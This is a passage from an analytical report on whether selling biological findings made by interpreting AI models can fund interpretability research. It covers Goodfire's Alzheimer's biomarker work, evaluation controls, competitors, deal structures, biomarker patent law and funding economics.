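Later results have been mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used autoencoder features to match items in collections such as knowledge graphs and formal mathematics. Before running one of the controls, the researchers wrote down that they would stand by their claim only if the trained features clearly beat a dictionary of random directions in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They report that the result does depend on the learned features. The random dictionary was at some disadvantage because 11% of its features never became active on a calibration sample. Still, few sellers of interpretability publish such a rule before they know the result.

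### Biological models against simple statistics

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) comes close to comparing biological findings made with and without opening the model. It examines Geneformer and scGPT, two foundation models each trained on gene activity in about 30 million individual cells. The task was to predict which genes change in activity when a laboratory suppresses another gene. Earlier work had looked for the answer in attention weights, the numbers inside a network that set how much its representation of one gene draws on another.

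In one widely used line of human cells, Geneformer's attention weights predicted the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.70, the same as simple correlation between genes. The variance of each gene's activity, which can be calculated without the model, reached 0.88. A logistic regression on three such statistics reached 0.895. Adding the attention weights lowered this by 0.0004, measured over more than half a million pairs of genes.

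A gene's variance is the same whichever gene the laboratory suppresses, so the high scores mostly mean that some genes are easily disturbed. A buyer who saw only the 0.70 score might have concluded that the network had encoded which genes control which. In a second type of cell, attention scored higher than correlation (0.75 to 0.66), but variance alone again scored higher than either.

Kendiukhov also tried autoencoders, a finer tool than attention weights. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes 82,525 features from Geneformer, about half of which matched entries in biological databases. Kendiukhov then compared the features with experiments that suppressed transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off. For only 3 of 48 factors, the features responded in a way specific to the genes that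 the factor regulates. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised this to 5, and Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in the model. If so, Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control others, and a better interpretability tool could not extract the missing information.

The same study reports that 99.8% of the features do not match any of the 50 main directions of variation in the activations, and presents this as evidence that standard linear methods miss them. But each layer has about 4,600 features, and 50 directions can closely match only a few of them, so a figure close to 100% was almost guaranteed.

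*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers trained probes to recognise cell types from several models' activations, then traced each prediction back through the network to individual genes. Marker genes, which biologists use to tell cell types apart, ranked much higher by their contribution to the prediction than by their activity in the cell. Among blood subtypes, the match with marker genes was also better when the prediction was correct, which makes the method a useful check on a model.

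Attribution would face harder competition as a way to discover new markers, because biologists find markers by comparing gene activity between cell types rather than by picking the most active genes in one cell. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also trained a model on simulated cells whose gene network they knew completely. Its average error across all genes was higher than that of predicting the mean response to a perturbation (0.855 against 0.606), though its predictions distinguished well between perturbations. They conclude that what attribution appears to show depends strongly on the baseline and on the null model, the untrained or randomised version used for comparison.

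### Cheaper routes to the same product

Ordinary statistics has the best record of the alternatives so far. In the study of 1,446 people, fragmentation measures predicted patients' outcomes in a group of 570 and again in a separate group of 231, a far larger check than 25 people. The study's summary mentions no method more elaborate than low-coverage sequencing and fragment analysis.

A customer can also study a model from outside, by changing its input and watching its output. Pleiades takes each methyl group as a separate token, so Prima Mente could delete those tokens from every fragment and rerun the diagnosis. It could then restore them, trim the fragments to a common length, and run it again. If only the trimming ruined the diagnosis, the classifier probably depended on length, and Prima Mente could have learned this without an autoencoder. But trimming also removes an end of the fragment,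 where an enzyme cut it, so Prima Mente would need to check whether losing that end was the cause instead.

Methods that don't open the model have done well in some cases. Marks reports that plain semantic search was a good baseline in a language model auditing exercise. In Goodfire's MAPS project, a standard calculation from a protein model's predictions did almost as well alone as it did with the full profile of named features added. A later MAPS predictor trained on the model's activations did better than either, so the internals improved accuracy, but the named features added little.

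Researchers can also build a model that is readable from the start. Two examples are Goodfire's final Alzheimer's classifier, a logistic regression on 11 measurements, and Kendiukhov's regression on three gene statistics. Anybody could train a classifier like Goodfire's on all nine kinds of fragment measurement without using the large network. A person still has to supply the measurements, so this approach can't find anything that nobody thought to measure.

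AI research agents, which plan and run analyses themselves, could make all of this cheaper, and Goodfire's customer Prima Mente is working on them. According to AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions*, Prima Mente shared first place in the competition with Biomni-AD, an agent that runs its own analyses on data selected by experts. The judges considered rigour, originality and the likelihood of speeding up research, so the prize is evidence of promise more than of a confirmed finding. FINGERS-7B, which belongs to a larger system of agents and models, combines several kinds of molecular data. MIT's Picower Institute reports that it has identified new biomarkers for presymptomatic Alzheimer's, which need testing in independent patients as much as fragment length does.

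These routes all need somebody to name the quantity first, except for agents, which might propose a new one themselves. Interpretability should therefore have its clearest advantage with signals nobody has named. Fragment length already had a name, a literature and a standard way to measure it, so it is a weak demonstration of what only interpretability can do. A much stronger demonstration would be an unlabelled feature that researchers learned to measure and that then predicted disease in new patients. Goodfire's projects with Arc, Mayo Clinic and Prima Mente have not yet produced one.

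### Controls a buyer should ask for

- A statistician should work on the same data and budget without the model, and commit to a ranking before seeing the seller's. Fragment length was already familiar from cancer research, and nobody knows whether this would have been enough to find it.
- The seller should repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. Heap and colleagues got convincing explanations from networks with random parameters, and the Montai team's probes read drug-likeness almost as well from an untrained model.
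- The seller should train several autoencoders from different random starting points and report how much of the output depends on what they fail to reconstruct. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between two such runs on a language model, and Korznikov's autoencoders missed most of the rarer features.
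- Removing the important features should damage the prediction much more than removing the same number of random ones. Goodfire's write-up of the Alzheimer's project gives no such result.
- The report should state how much the new signal adds to the best simple method, with a confidence interval for the gain. Attention weights looked informative until Kendiukhov added them to three basic statistics, and the 11 length measurements still lack such a test against p-tau217.
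- The seller should hand over the sample list, settings and code, so that another group can repeat the work and apply the finished classifier to patients from a different site. The team that tried to reproduce the tree of life in Evo 2 had to guess which species Goodfire used, and got much weaker correlations.

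## Who pays, who owns the finding, and who else sells this?

A careful buyer would write controls like these into the contract, along with the price and who owns any finding. None of Goodfire's scientific partners seems to have published a fee, a royalty rate or an ownership clause. In the United States, a biomarker like fragment length is hard to patent because courts treat a link between a measurement and a disease as a fact of nature.

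### What Goodfire's partners have disclosed

Prima Mente is the only scientific partner that Goodfire clearly presents as a customer. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) calls it one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire says that after Prima Mente finished training Pleiades, Goodfire's research scientists embedded in Prima Mente's team and built the process for finding biomarkers. This sounds like paid consulting, but Goodfire's page gives no price, and young companies sometimes charge early customers little or nothing in return for a success story.

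Ownership is just as unclear. Fifteen people from Goodfire and Prima Mente signed the January 2026 account of the companies' Alzheimer's work, which mentions no patent. If scientists from both companies were joint inventors on a US patent, each company could by default use and license the invention without asking the other or sharing the income. In the United Kingdom, where Prima Mente has an office, a co-owner can use the invention but needs the other's consent to license it. Companies normally replace these defaults with a contract, but the one between Goodfire and Prima Mente is not public.

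The Arc Institute is a research collaborator of Goodfire's, and neither has mentioned a payment. Drug Discovery News' *AI model trained on 100,000 species* describes Goodfire as helping to build visualisation tools for Evo 2. Arc gave the model away, so the two had little to divide in a contract.

Mayo Clinic has disclosed slightly more. Goodfire's September 2025 announcement says that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and will spend any revenue on its nonprofit mission. That interest could be shares in Goodfire, licence fees or a portion of sales. Any of these would bring Mayo money from the technology, whereas an ordinary customer would pay for it. Mayo's doctors are therefore helping to develop and judge a technology whose success would benefit their employer. This is common in academic medicine, and it is why hospitals publish such statements.

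The fourth partner, Radical AI, develops new materials using AI models and automated laboratories. In July 2025, Goodfire announced in *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability* that the two companies were building models that propose a material for a desired function. Goodfire promised to share details of the results as the work progressed, but the announcement doesn't include fee or ownership terms. Goodfire's February 2026 funding announcement named Arc, Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente as partners but not Radical AI. The list was not meant to be complete, so the omission may not be significant.

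### Other companies that sell insight from models

Leap Laboratories started with a broader plan. Its 2023 launch post describes a "universal interpretability engine" that would take in any model, ideally with its training data, and explain what the model had learned. The company wanted to slow down potentially dangerous general-purpose AI by exposing its weaknesses, and to put a safety-focused interpretability system in every leading AI lab. It called AI for scientific progress "an important side quest".

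Leap then made science its product. It now sells the Discovery Engine, which trains a network on a customer's own dataset and uses interpretability methods to extract the patterns the network learned. This widens the market, because Leap's customers need only data, whereas Goodfire's discovery work requires a trained model worth studying.

In its own paper, *The Discovery Engine*, Leap claims that the system works with hundreds of samples and is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis. It also claims that the search is free of bias and assumptions, which cannot be quite right, since somebody chose what to measure and in whom. Being able to work with small samples is an advantage in fields where each sample is expensive. But small samples also make flukes more likely, especially when a system looks for complicated combinations of variables. Goodfire faced the same problem in the Alzheimer's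 project.

In a 2025 benchmark, Leap's researchers compared the engine with machine-learning models from five peer-reviewed papers in fields such as medicine and materials science. They reported that it predicted at least as well as the published models each time. This is good evidence that the engine fits useful models without much human effort, but weaker evidence for the patterns it finds, which still need testing on new data.

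Leap's entry in a startup contest at The AI Conference lists two novel discoveries, 11 ongoing scientific collaborations and negotiations over a first industry pilot. The company apparently had no industrial customer then, and it does not seem to have named one since.

Reticular, founded by two MIT graduates, offered drug companies control over protein models instead of findings from them. It went through the startup programme Y Combinator in 2024. At its launch, it promised its "design partners" that they could steer a model towards proteins with the properties they wanted, and would get readable biological features behind each design. Its demonstration steered a model towards brighter versions of a fluorescent protein, but the launch notice gives no laboratory measurements. A 2025 profile of Goodfire by Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, reports that Reticular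 trained autoencoders on a version of ESM-2 and used them to control how much of a protein is exposed to water. Of the four competitors in the profile, only Reticular specialised in biology. It seems to have announced no customer or product since, and it is unclear whether it is still operating.

Guide Labs tries to make the extraction step unnecessary. It trains models whose predictions pass through concepts that a person can name, so users can trace an output without adding an autoencoder afterwards. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built this way. Guide Labs sells models, not biomarkers, but its approach would threaten Goodfire's business if it worked equally well for DNA, because customers would need fewer researchers to interpret the result. But the concepts still need names, so such a model could have the same difficulty as a probe with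 undiscovered biology.

### Who loses money if the finding fails?

Most candidate biomarkers fail, so the method of payment matters a good deal to both sides.

| How the seller charges | If the finding fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Project fee | The customer loses the fee | The customer keeps the gain |
| Software subscription or metered use | The customer loses its payments and its staff's time | The customer keeps the gain |
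| Milestone payments and royalties | The seller loses most of the value of its work | Both gain |
| Shares in the customer | The seller's shares may lose value | Both gain |
| Seller keeps and develops the finding | The seller loses the research and the trials | The seller keeps the gain |

Goodfire's known prices all belong in the first two rows. Besides Silico subscriptions and staffed projects, the company has sold metered access to its older Ember platform. Contrary Research lists prices of $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens, depending on model size, and a limit of 50,000 tokens per minute for each organisation. A customer that used the most expensive model at that limit nonstop for a year would have paid about $50,000, while a single staffed project can cost more than 20 times as much.

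Drug companies often pay a small sum upfront and potentially much more later. BioWorld's *AI drug discovery* reports that in 2023 Sanofi agreed to pay the AI company Biomap $10 million upfront and potentially $1 billion later, so only about 1% of the possible total was guaranteed. No interpretability company seems to have announced a deal like this.

A seller might not want to be paid only when a finding ends up in a product, because each success would have to bring in a large payment. As a rough calculation, suppose the seller would normally charge $1 million for a project, and one finding in 20 ends up in a product. To earn the same on average, it would need $20 million for each success, or about $52 million if the money arrived ten years later and investors wanted a 10% return each year. A successful drug could support a payment of that size more easily than a blood test could.

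Royalties are also harder to negotiate without a patent. A drug royalty usually rests on a patent for the molecule, which stops competitors from selling it without paying. If nobody can patent a biomarker, a contract can still oblige the customer to pay royalties, but competitors who read about the finding can use it for free. The customer would then have a good reason to refuse such terms.

Taking shares in a customer avoids this, because the seller gains when the whole company does well. But the seller also takes on risks unrelated to its work, such as a failed trial of another product. The customer faces risks too if somebody buys the seller. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire in the summer of 2026. A hospital or biotech company with unpublished findings at Goodfire would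 want its contract to cover an acquisition.

Keeping the finding means becoming a diagnostics company, which can take a long time. Scientists at Washington University in St. Louis co-founded C2N Diagnostics in 2007, and the company acquired exclusive rights to patented technologies from their laboratories, according to WashU. C2N now sells an Alzheimer's blood test cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The clearance came at least 18 years after the company began, since the FDA first cleared a blood test for the disease in 2025. Goodfire has no clinical business. Prima Mente has a laboratory, runs trials and hopes to design drugs itself, as it told GEN, so it is the natural owner of anything that comes out of Pleiades.

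### Why US courts reject patents on correlations

US patent law covers any new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter, but courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to medical testing. Prometheus Laboratories held patents on a way to adjust the dose of certain drugs for autoimmune disease. A doctor gave the drug and measured a breakdown product in the patient's blood, with one level indicating that the dose was too low and a higher level that it was too high. The justices unanimously decided that the relationship between those levels and the drug's effects was a law of nature, and that the other steps were routine. Mayo Clinic's laboratory business, which had wanted to sell a competing test, won the case. Mayo Clinic is now Goodfire's partner, and the ruling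 makes their joint findings hard to patent.

Courts now first decide whether a patent claim is directed to something in the excluded categories. If it is, they ask whether the claim adds an inventive step beyond what people in the field already do.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied this in *Ariosa v. Sequenom* (2015). Two scientists had discovered that a pregnant woman's plasma contains DNA from the fetus, which made it possible to test for some genetic conditions without putting a needle into the womb. Their patent claimed a method of copying and detecting that DNA. The court accepted that this may have been a significant contribution to medicine, but held the claims invalid because the fetal DNA is natural and the copying technique was standard.

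A patent on Goodfire's biomarker would have much the same weakness. The link between short fragments and Alzheimer's, if real, is natural. Laboratories already measure fragment length, and a court could call the logistic regression that scores it an abstract idea. Using a large neural network to find the signal would not help, since a patent depends on what it claims, not on how hard the discovery was. Adding AI to the claim would not be enough either. Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bulletin New USPTO Guidance And AI Risks* (2026) describes a recent decision as a warning that applying a generic machine-learning model in a new setting does not make an invention eligible.

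Patent examiners have already objected to similar claims. In a rejection republished on the site Prosecution Insights, an examiner called claims about where cell-free DNA fragments end "a natural correlation and an abstract idea" and found that they did not add significantly more. In another document on the site, an examiner treats identifying patterns in the fragments' end sequences as mathematics or mental steps. Applicants can amend their claims or appeal, so neither document shows that such patents are impossible.

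In *Illumina v. Ariosa* (2020), however, the Federal Circuit upheld claims to a method of preparing a blood sample by removing DNA fragments above a certain size, which leaves a higher proportion of fetal DNA. The claims covered a physical process, not a diagnosis. By analogy, a laboratory that invented a way to isolate the fragments most informative about Alzheimer's might get a patent on it. Goodfire did not extract such a method from Pleiades, and developing one would take laboratory work.

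Companies that design things can get patents more easily. A new material or an engineered protein is a composition of matter, and courts accept patents on compositions that differ enough from anything in nature. Radical AI and Reticular's intended customers could therefore patent what a model helped them make, while a hospital usually can't patent a fact it learns about disease.

### The law in late 2026

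The US Patent and Trademark Office has become more welcoming. On his first full day as director, John Squires signed two patents, one of them on medical diagnostics, to signal that such inventions remain eligible, according to USPTO (2025). In December 2025 the office issued guidance on declarations, which let applicants submit evidence that their invention is eligible. It replaced that guidance with an updated memorandum on April 30, 2026.

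But courts decide whether a patent survives a lawsuit, and Law360 reports that the Federal Circuit still applies the strict test rigorously. A diagnostic patent may therefore be easier to obtain than it was a few years ago but still hard to enforce. The Supreme Court has shown little interest in changing this. On November 16, 2026, it declined to hear two more eligibility cases, both about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

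Congress could change the rule with the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would abolish the court-created exceptions. The legal news service MLex notes that this would not guarantee anyone a patent, because arguments would move to whether the invention is obvious and adequately described in the patent. Obviousness could be a serious problem for a patent on fragment length, which cancer researchers had already used for years.

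The main argument for the bill is that companies will not pay for clinical studies if competitors can copy the result. C4IP, an advocacy group chaired by two former directors of the patent office, argues in its *Letter RE Hearing on Patent Eligibility* (2026) that researchers and investors are abandoning promising diagnostics for this reason. Some judges share its concern. In *Athena v. Mayo* (2019), about a blood test for an autoimmune disease, the Federal Circuit declined to rehear a decision against the patent owner, and several of its judges asked Congress to step in. One of them called the result for diagnostics patents "problematic", according to C4IP's *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* (2026).

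Opponents of the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA) worry that patients would pay more for tests and that companies would patent genes again. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard both sides on July 14, 2026. Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs* reports that several senators strongly supported the bill and others had reservations about health costs. Thom Tillis, the bill's lead sponsor, signalled that he was willing to adjust it in response to the concerns about genes (McDermott, 2026, *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns*).

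It is unclear how much damage the current rule does. The FDA has cleared four Alzheimer's blood tests while the rule has been in force, so it has not stopped companies from investing in this disease. But those tests measure proteins that scientists had studied for many years, and a company with a weaker lead, such as fragment length, may find it harder to raise money for large studies without a patent. The bill was still pending in mid-November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Tillis is also leaving the Senate then, so a company signing a contract now should assume that the current law will continue.

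### Europe is more generous, but stricter about timing

European patent law also excludes discoveries as such, but it is more willing to accept a practical use of one. It excludes diagnostic methods that a doctor practises on the body, but not laboratory tests on blood samples. In 2017 the High Court in London upheld the European counterpart of the fetal DNA patent that US courts had struck down in *Ariosa*. Crane (2026), in *PERA*, describes a wider pattern of US courts invalidating diagnostic and gene claims of a kind that other countries protect.

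A European patent on fragment length would still have to be new and not obvious. In Europe, an inventor's own publication generally counts against a later application. Goodfire and Prima Mente published the finding on January 28, 2026, so they had to file before that date to protect it there. US law gives inventors a year after their own publication to file, so the US deadline is January 28, 2027.

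Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. If one of the companies filed just before the finding was published, its application would become public around July 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is trying to patent the biomarker or has left it free for others to use.

### Keeping a finding secret or giving it away

A company can also protect a finding by keeping it secret. A laboratory can sell test results without revealing the formula that produces them, and trade secret law would protect the formula against theft. The law would not stop another laboratory from discovering the same signal, which is a serious weakness for fragment length because several groups already study it. Secrecy also makes it harder to convince doctors, who may not trust a score that no independent group has checked.

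Regulation gives partial protection against competitors. A competitor that wants to sell an equivalent test in the United States generally has to show the FDA that its own version works, which takes time and requires patients. But FDA clearance covers a particular test, so others can develop their own tests for the same biomarker. Prima Mente's most durable advantage may therefore be its blood samples, brain tissue and clinical data, which a competitor would have to collect from scratch.

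Goodfire and its partners have published most of what they have announced. The Evo 2 features appeared in *Nature*, and the Arc Institute counts more than 100,000 downloads of its models and 48,000 of the training data. The Mayo Clinic project led to a free website and an open dataset, *EVEE*, with 35 gigabytes of predictions. The Alzheimer's finding is free to read on Goodfire's site.

The partners have different reasons to release their results. Arc is a nonprofit that benefits when other scientists use its work. Mayo Clinic needs other laboratories to use and challenge EVEE's predictions if those predictions are to help classify uncertain variants. If Mayo's financial interest is in the underlying technology, free predictions also advertise it. For Prima Mente, publication attracts investors and scientific partners, and makes it harder for anyone else to patent the same idea later. Prima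 Mente also gives up little under US law by publishing, because the correlation itself was unlikely to be patentable.

A partner that files for a patent first can publish a finding and still keep the rights to it. Washington University scientists published a method for detecting Alzheimer's from RNA fragments in the blood in 2023. The university's technology office lists the method as patent pending under the title *Improved Alzheimer’s Disease Detection Using Cell-Free RNA Analysis*, so a company that wanted to develop the test would probably need a licence. Seven people at Goodfire worked with Prima Mente staff on the two companies' Alzheimer's write-up. Anyone with suitable blood samples can now pursue that idea without paying either company, unless a patent application turns up.

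## Can selling scientific insight pay for interpretability research?

Biomarkers are hard to patent and Goodfire's partners publish most of what they find, so an interpretability company has to make its money from fees. There is no public evidence that fees from scientific work cover the cost of the research. Goodfire runs mainly on money from investors, about $207 million since 2024, and its newest product is for anyone who trains an AI model, in biology or any other field.

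### Investors pay for the work now

Goodfire raised its first $7 million in August 2024, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, as Deng reported in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024). The company was then offering tools to let software developers debug and edit language models, and the announcement doesn't mention scientific discovery. The announcement describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated mission against profit. Goodfire can therefore fund unprofitable research for as long as its investors tolerate it.

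Goodfire raised its next $50 million in April 2025, in a round led by Menlo Ventures with Anthropic among the investors. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the investment as a bet on making neural networks understandable and steerable, which is an argument about AI safety. The announcement's scientific claim comes from Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, who credits Goodfire's tools with extracting "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2. Neither Goodfire nor the Arc Institute has published an example that was new to biologists.

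By February 2026 science had become one of Goodfire's two main lines of business. That month the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, from investors including B Capital, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt. Its announcement presented the Alzheimer's biomarkers, which it had published eight days earlier, as a major finding. Scientific results may therefore already help to pay for interpretability research, by persuading investors that the methods work. But investors expect to get their money back from sales or from a buyer for the company, so Goodfire still has to work out who its customers are.

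Goodfire has not published its revenue, and there seems to be no reliable outside estimate. The split between scientific and other customers is also unknown. Contrary Research puts the market for "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of software for auditing models, so it is of little help in estimating what a hospital would pay to have a model searched for biomarkers.

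Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was not making significant money on individual subscriptions to Silico, its research platform. The $1,000 monthly fee buys enough credit for five to ten automated experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Out of that, Goodfire has to pay for computing and for the Anthropic and OpenAI models that Silico runs on. Goodfire also plans grants for researchers in life sciences and AI safety, so it probably doesn't expect many academic biologists to pay the full price. If Goodfire makes significant money from science today, it must come from the staffed projects.

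### What a budget of $50 million would need

Suppose a company employs 100 people at a cost of $500,000 each per year, including salaries, computing and offices. It would spend $50 million a year and need 25 staffed projects a year, at $2 million each, to break even. Goodfire has named four scientific partners, and only Prima Mente is clearly a customer. If all four had paid $2 million in the same year, they would have covered 16% of that $50 million.

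Those 25 projects also take up staff. A project that needs two people for a year costs $1 million to deliver, which leaves $1 million for research that no customer ordered. Half of the 100 employees would then work for customers and half on research. The Alzheimer's write-up lists seven people from Goodfire, and if each of them spent four months on the project, it took a little over two years of one person's time. Small changes in this number matter a great deal:

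| Staff-years per project | Left over per project | Projects a year needed to fund 50 researchers | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 million | 17 | 67 |
| 2 | $1 million | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | $0.5 million | 50 | 200 |
| 4 | Nothing | No number is enough | – |

If each project brings in enough to pay four people, a company that needs three people per project instead of two has to find twice as many customers to support the same research group. Consulting firms commonly have this problem, since their revenue grows only about as fast as their staff.

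Project work and research overlap more than they appear to in the table. Goodfire's work on Evo 2 served a partner and also produced published methods, so some of the hours were both project work and research. A customer who wants a biomarker will pay for work that also develops methods only when the standard ones aren't good enough for its problem.

Software avoids the staffing problem but needs far more customers. At $12,000 a year per seat, the same $50 million would take almost 4,200 Silico seats, even if the experiments cost nothing to run.

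### What drug companies pay for this kind of insight

Drug companies pay large sums for claims about disease derived from large models. None of the deals announced so far is with an interpretability company, so the comparison has to be with companies that sell similar claims obtained by other methods.

Recursion is a drug discovery company that runs very large-scale experiments on cells and trains its own models on the results. With Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, it grew more than a trillion neurons from stem cells, compared the effects of more than 17,000 genes, and looked for unstudied genes that behaved like known causes of neurological disease. In August 2026, Recursion (2026) announced that Genentech had moved the first target from this search into a joint drug discovery programme. A target is a molecule in the body that a drug could act on. Like a biomarker, it is an insight that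 another company can use without the model.

Roche and Genentech have paid Recursion more than $216 million so far. Recursion reports upfront and milestone payments as one sum, so the total doesn't show how much was guaranteed. Roche and Genentech could pay over $300 million more for each future drug programme, depending on development and sales.

Immunai, a New York company that maps the immune system with single-cell measurements and foundation models, has worked with AstraZeneca since late 2022. Immunai (2026) announced in May that it could receive up to $37.5 million over 2026 and 2027 for work on cancer drugs, but did not say how much of that AstraZeneca had committed. Under an earlier extension, Immunai was due to receive $18 million for a first phase, according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca extends AI immuno-oncology R&D pact with Immunai*. A third deal, the closest to the sale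 of a single finding, gave AstraZeneca exclusive rights to develop drugs against one target that Immunai had identified in inflammatory bowel disease, for an undisclosed upfront payment and up to $85 million in total, the Israeli business site CTech reported.

| Deal | Paid or committed | Headline maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Roche and Genentech with Recursion | Over $216 million paid | Over $300 million more per drug programme |
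| AstraZeneca with Immunai, earlier cancer work | $18 million for the first phase | Not disclosed |
| AstraZeneca with Immunai, bowel-disease target | Upfront payment, amount undisclosed | $85 million |
| AstraZeneca with Immunai, 2026–27 | Not disclosed | $37.5 million |
| Sanofi with Biomap | $10 million upfront | About $1 billion |

Recursion expects cash operating costs of $375 million in 2026. Its partners have paid it more than $500 million over the life of all its deals, enough to cover about 16 months at that rate. The comparison is harsh because those costs include clinical trials of Recursion's own drugs. Its finance chief, Ben Taylor, said the partnerships are designed to at least break even on direct costs from the start. A partnership that only breaks even on direct costs pays for its own experiments and contributes nothing to general research until milestone payments arrive.

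Immunai has over 170 staff and has raised close to $270 million. If AstraZeneca pays the full $37.5 million, that comes to about $110,000 a year per employee, much less than it costs to employ a scientist in New York. Immunai has other customers, but even as a successful seller with a loyal buyer, it has needed a lot of investors' money.

These companies also sell services built on their own data, whereas Goodfire usually works on a model and data that belong to somebody else. *Immunai's digital 'plumbing' keeps AstraZeneca coming back* (Buntz, 2026) describes how Immunai asks customers to send in stored samples from their clinical trials, measures them in its own laboratory, and compares them with a database of more than 300,000 others. Recursion holds 50 petabytes of its own data. Its chief executive, Najat Khan, doesn't regard its models as the main advantage, and the company has released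 one of them, Nesso-1, as open source. A customer would probably pay less for analysis alone than for analysis plus measurements that nobody else can supply, so the prices in the table are better read as a ceiling on what Goodfire could charge.

### What an $85 million deal is worth

The gap between headline and value is easiest to see in a worked example. Take a deal with the same $85 million maximum as Immunai's bowel-disease target, and invent the payments, the chances and the timing:

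| Payment | Amount | Chance of being reached | Expected value | Years after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On signing | $5 million | 100% | $5 million | 0 |
| Laboratory tests confirm the target | $5 million | 50% | $2.5 million | 2 |
| First trial in people begins | $10 million | 30% | $3 million | 3 |
| Second-stage trial begins | $15 million | 15% | $2.25 million | 5 |
| Regulator approves the drug | $50 million | 3% | $1.5 million | 10 |
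| Total | $85 million | | $14.25 million | |

At these chances, one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, close to the usual industry estimate. On these assumptions the deal is worth $14.25 million on average, or 17% of the headline value. If the seller's investors want a return of 10% a year, later payments are worth less today, and the deal's value falls to about $11.3 million, 44% of which is the signing payment.

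The headline figure is also easy to inflate. Doubling the approval payment would raise the maximum from $85 million to $135 million but add only $1.5 million to the expected value. The signing payment is a better measure of how much a buyer believes in a finding.

Suppose the invented company gives up project fees and signs four of these deals a year. It collects $20 million in each of the first two years. Milestone payments from earlier deals then begin to arrive, and average yearly income passes $50 million in the sixth year. Over the first five years the company falls about $96 million short of its costs, which investors would have to cover. That is less than Goodfire raised in February 2026, so the plan is conceivable. But it requires four deals a year from the start, and no company of this kind has announced even one.

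The income would also be uneven. At four deals a year and a 3% chance of approval, one drug would reach the market about every eight years on average. The example concerns drug targets, and a diagnostic biomarker like fragment length would earn much smaller milestone payments unless the buyer wanted it for choosing patients in a valuable drug trial.

### Reasons to expect a lasting market

The strongest reason to think so is that failed drugs are expensive. Buntz cites a Deloitte estimate that the 20 largest drug companies spend an average of $2.67 billion, including the cost of failures, for each new drug that reaches the market. A $2 million project would pay for itself if it cut that cost by about 0.075 percent.

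The saving also applies at a smaller scale. If a validation study costs $5 million and one candidate in ten succeeds, each success costs $50 million on average. Raising the success rate to 15% cuts that to about $33 million. Buyers can't check such an improvement before paying for it, but a seller could build a track record over several projects.

AstraZeneca has now expanded its work with Immunai three times, which suggests that buyers do eventually see value. Immunai's chief executive, Noam Solomon, told Buntz that drug companies typically want to know which patients to enrol in a trial, which biomarker warns of a toxic reaction, or what dose to give. These questions come up again with every drug. Bristol Myers Squibb signed with the company in January 2026, and by late June Immunai (2026) had added Boehringer Ingelheim, to look for immune-cell problems shared by cancer and autoimmune disease.

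The number of scientific models is also growing, and each new one has to be examined separately. A sparse autoencoder trained on Pleiades, for example, will not work on Pleiades 2. Helical, a startup that builds software around biological foundation models, was founded because drug companies' scientists struggled to turn these models' outputs into decisions they could defend, according to SiliconANGLE's *Helical raises $10M to bridge the gap between foundation models* (2026). It already works with Pfizer on blood markers of drug safety. Prima Mente had much the same difficulty as Helical's customers, but Helical addresses it with reproducible workflows rather than by studying activations.

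Doctors and regulators may also create demand for checks on AI models. In its list of services for life-science customers, Goodfire puts checking what a model has learned ahead of discovery. Goodfire says its agreement with Mayo Clinic also aims to catch spurious correlations and reduce bias. Checking models may be a steadier business than finding biomarkers, because a discovery is made only once, while a hospital has reason to recheck a diagnostic model whenever the model or the patients change.

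Regulation may not oblige anyone to buy interpretability work. Contrary Research points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires transparency from high-risk systems, but a developer might comply with documentation and good test results, without examining the network's internals. The protein tests for Alzheimer's won approval in the United States because measurements in patients supported them, and a diagnostic model could be approved the same way.

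### Reasons to doubt it

Validation takes longer than a startup's money lasts. At the invented company's spending rate, Goodfire's $150 million would last three years, and the Alzheimer's finding still has no result from a larger group. Recursion and Genentech tested each predicted target in stages, checking first that it belonged to the right biological pathway, then that altering it improved cell function, and finally that it affected the disease in several independent kinds of experiment. Until a few findings have passed similar tests, a company selling extracted insights has to ask customers to trust them.

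Few potential customers own a model worth examining. Goodfire offers Silico to companies that train or fine-tune their own models, and most hospitals and small biotech firms do neither. This matters a little less because customers can use public models, as Mayo Clinic's project did with Evo 2. But competitors can examine a public model too, so the customer is paying for a head start that may be short.

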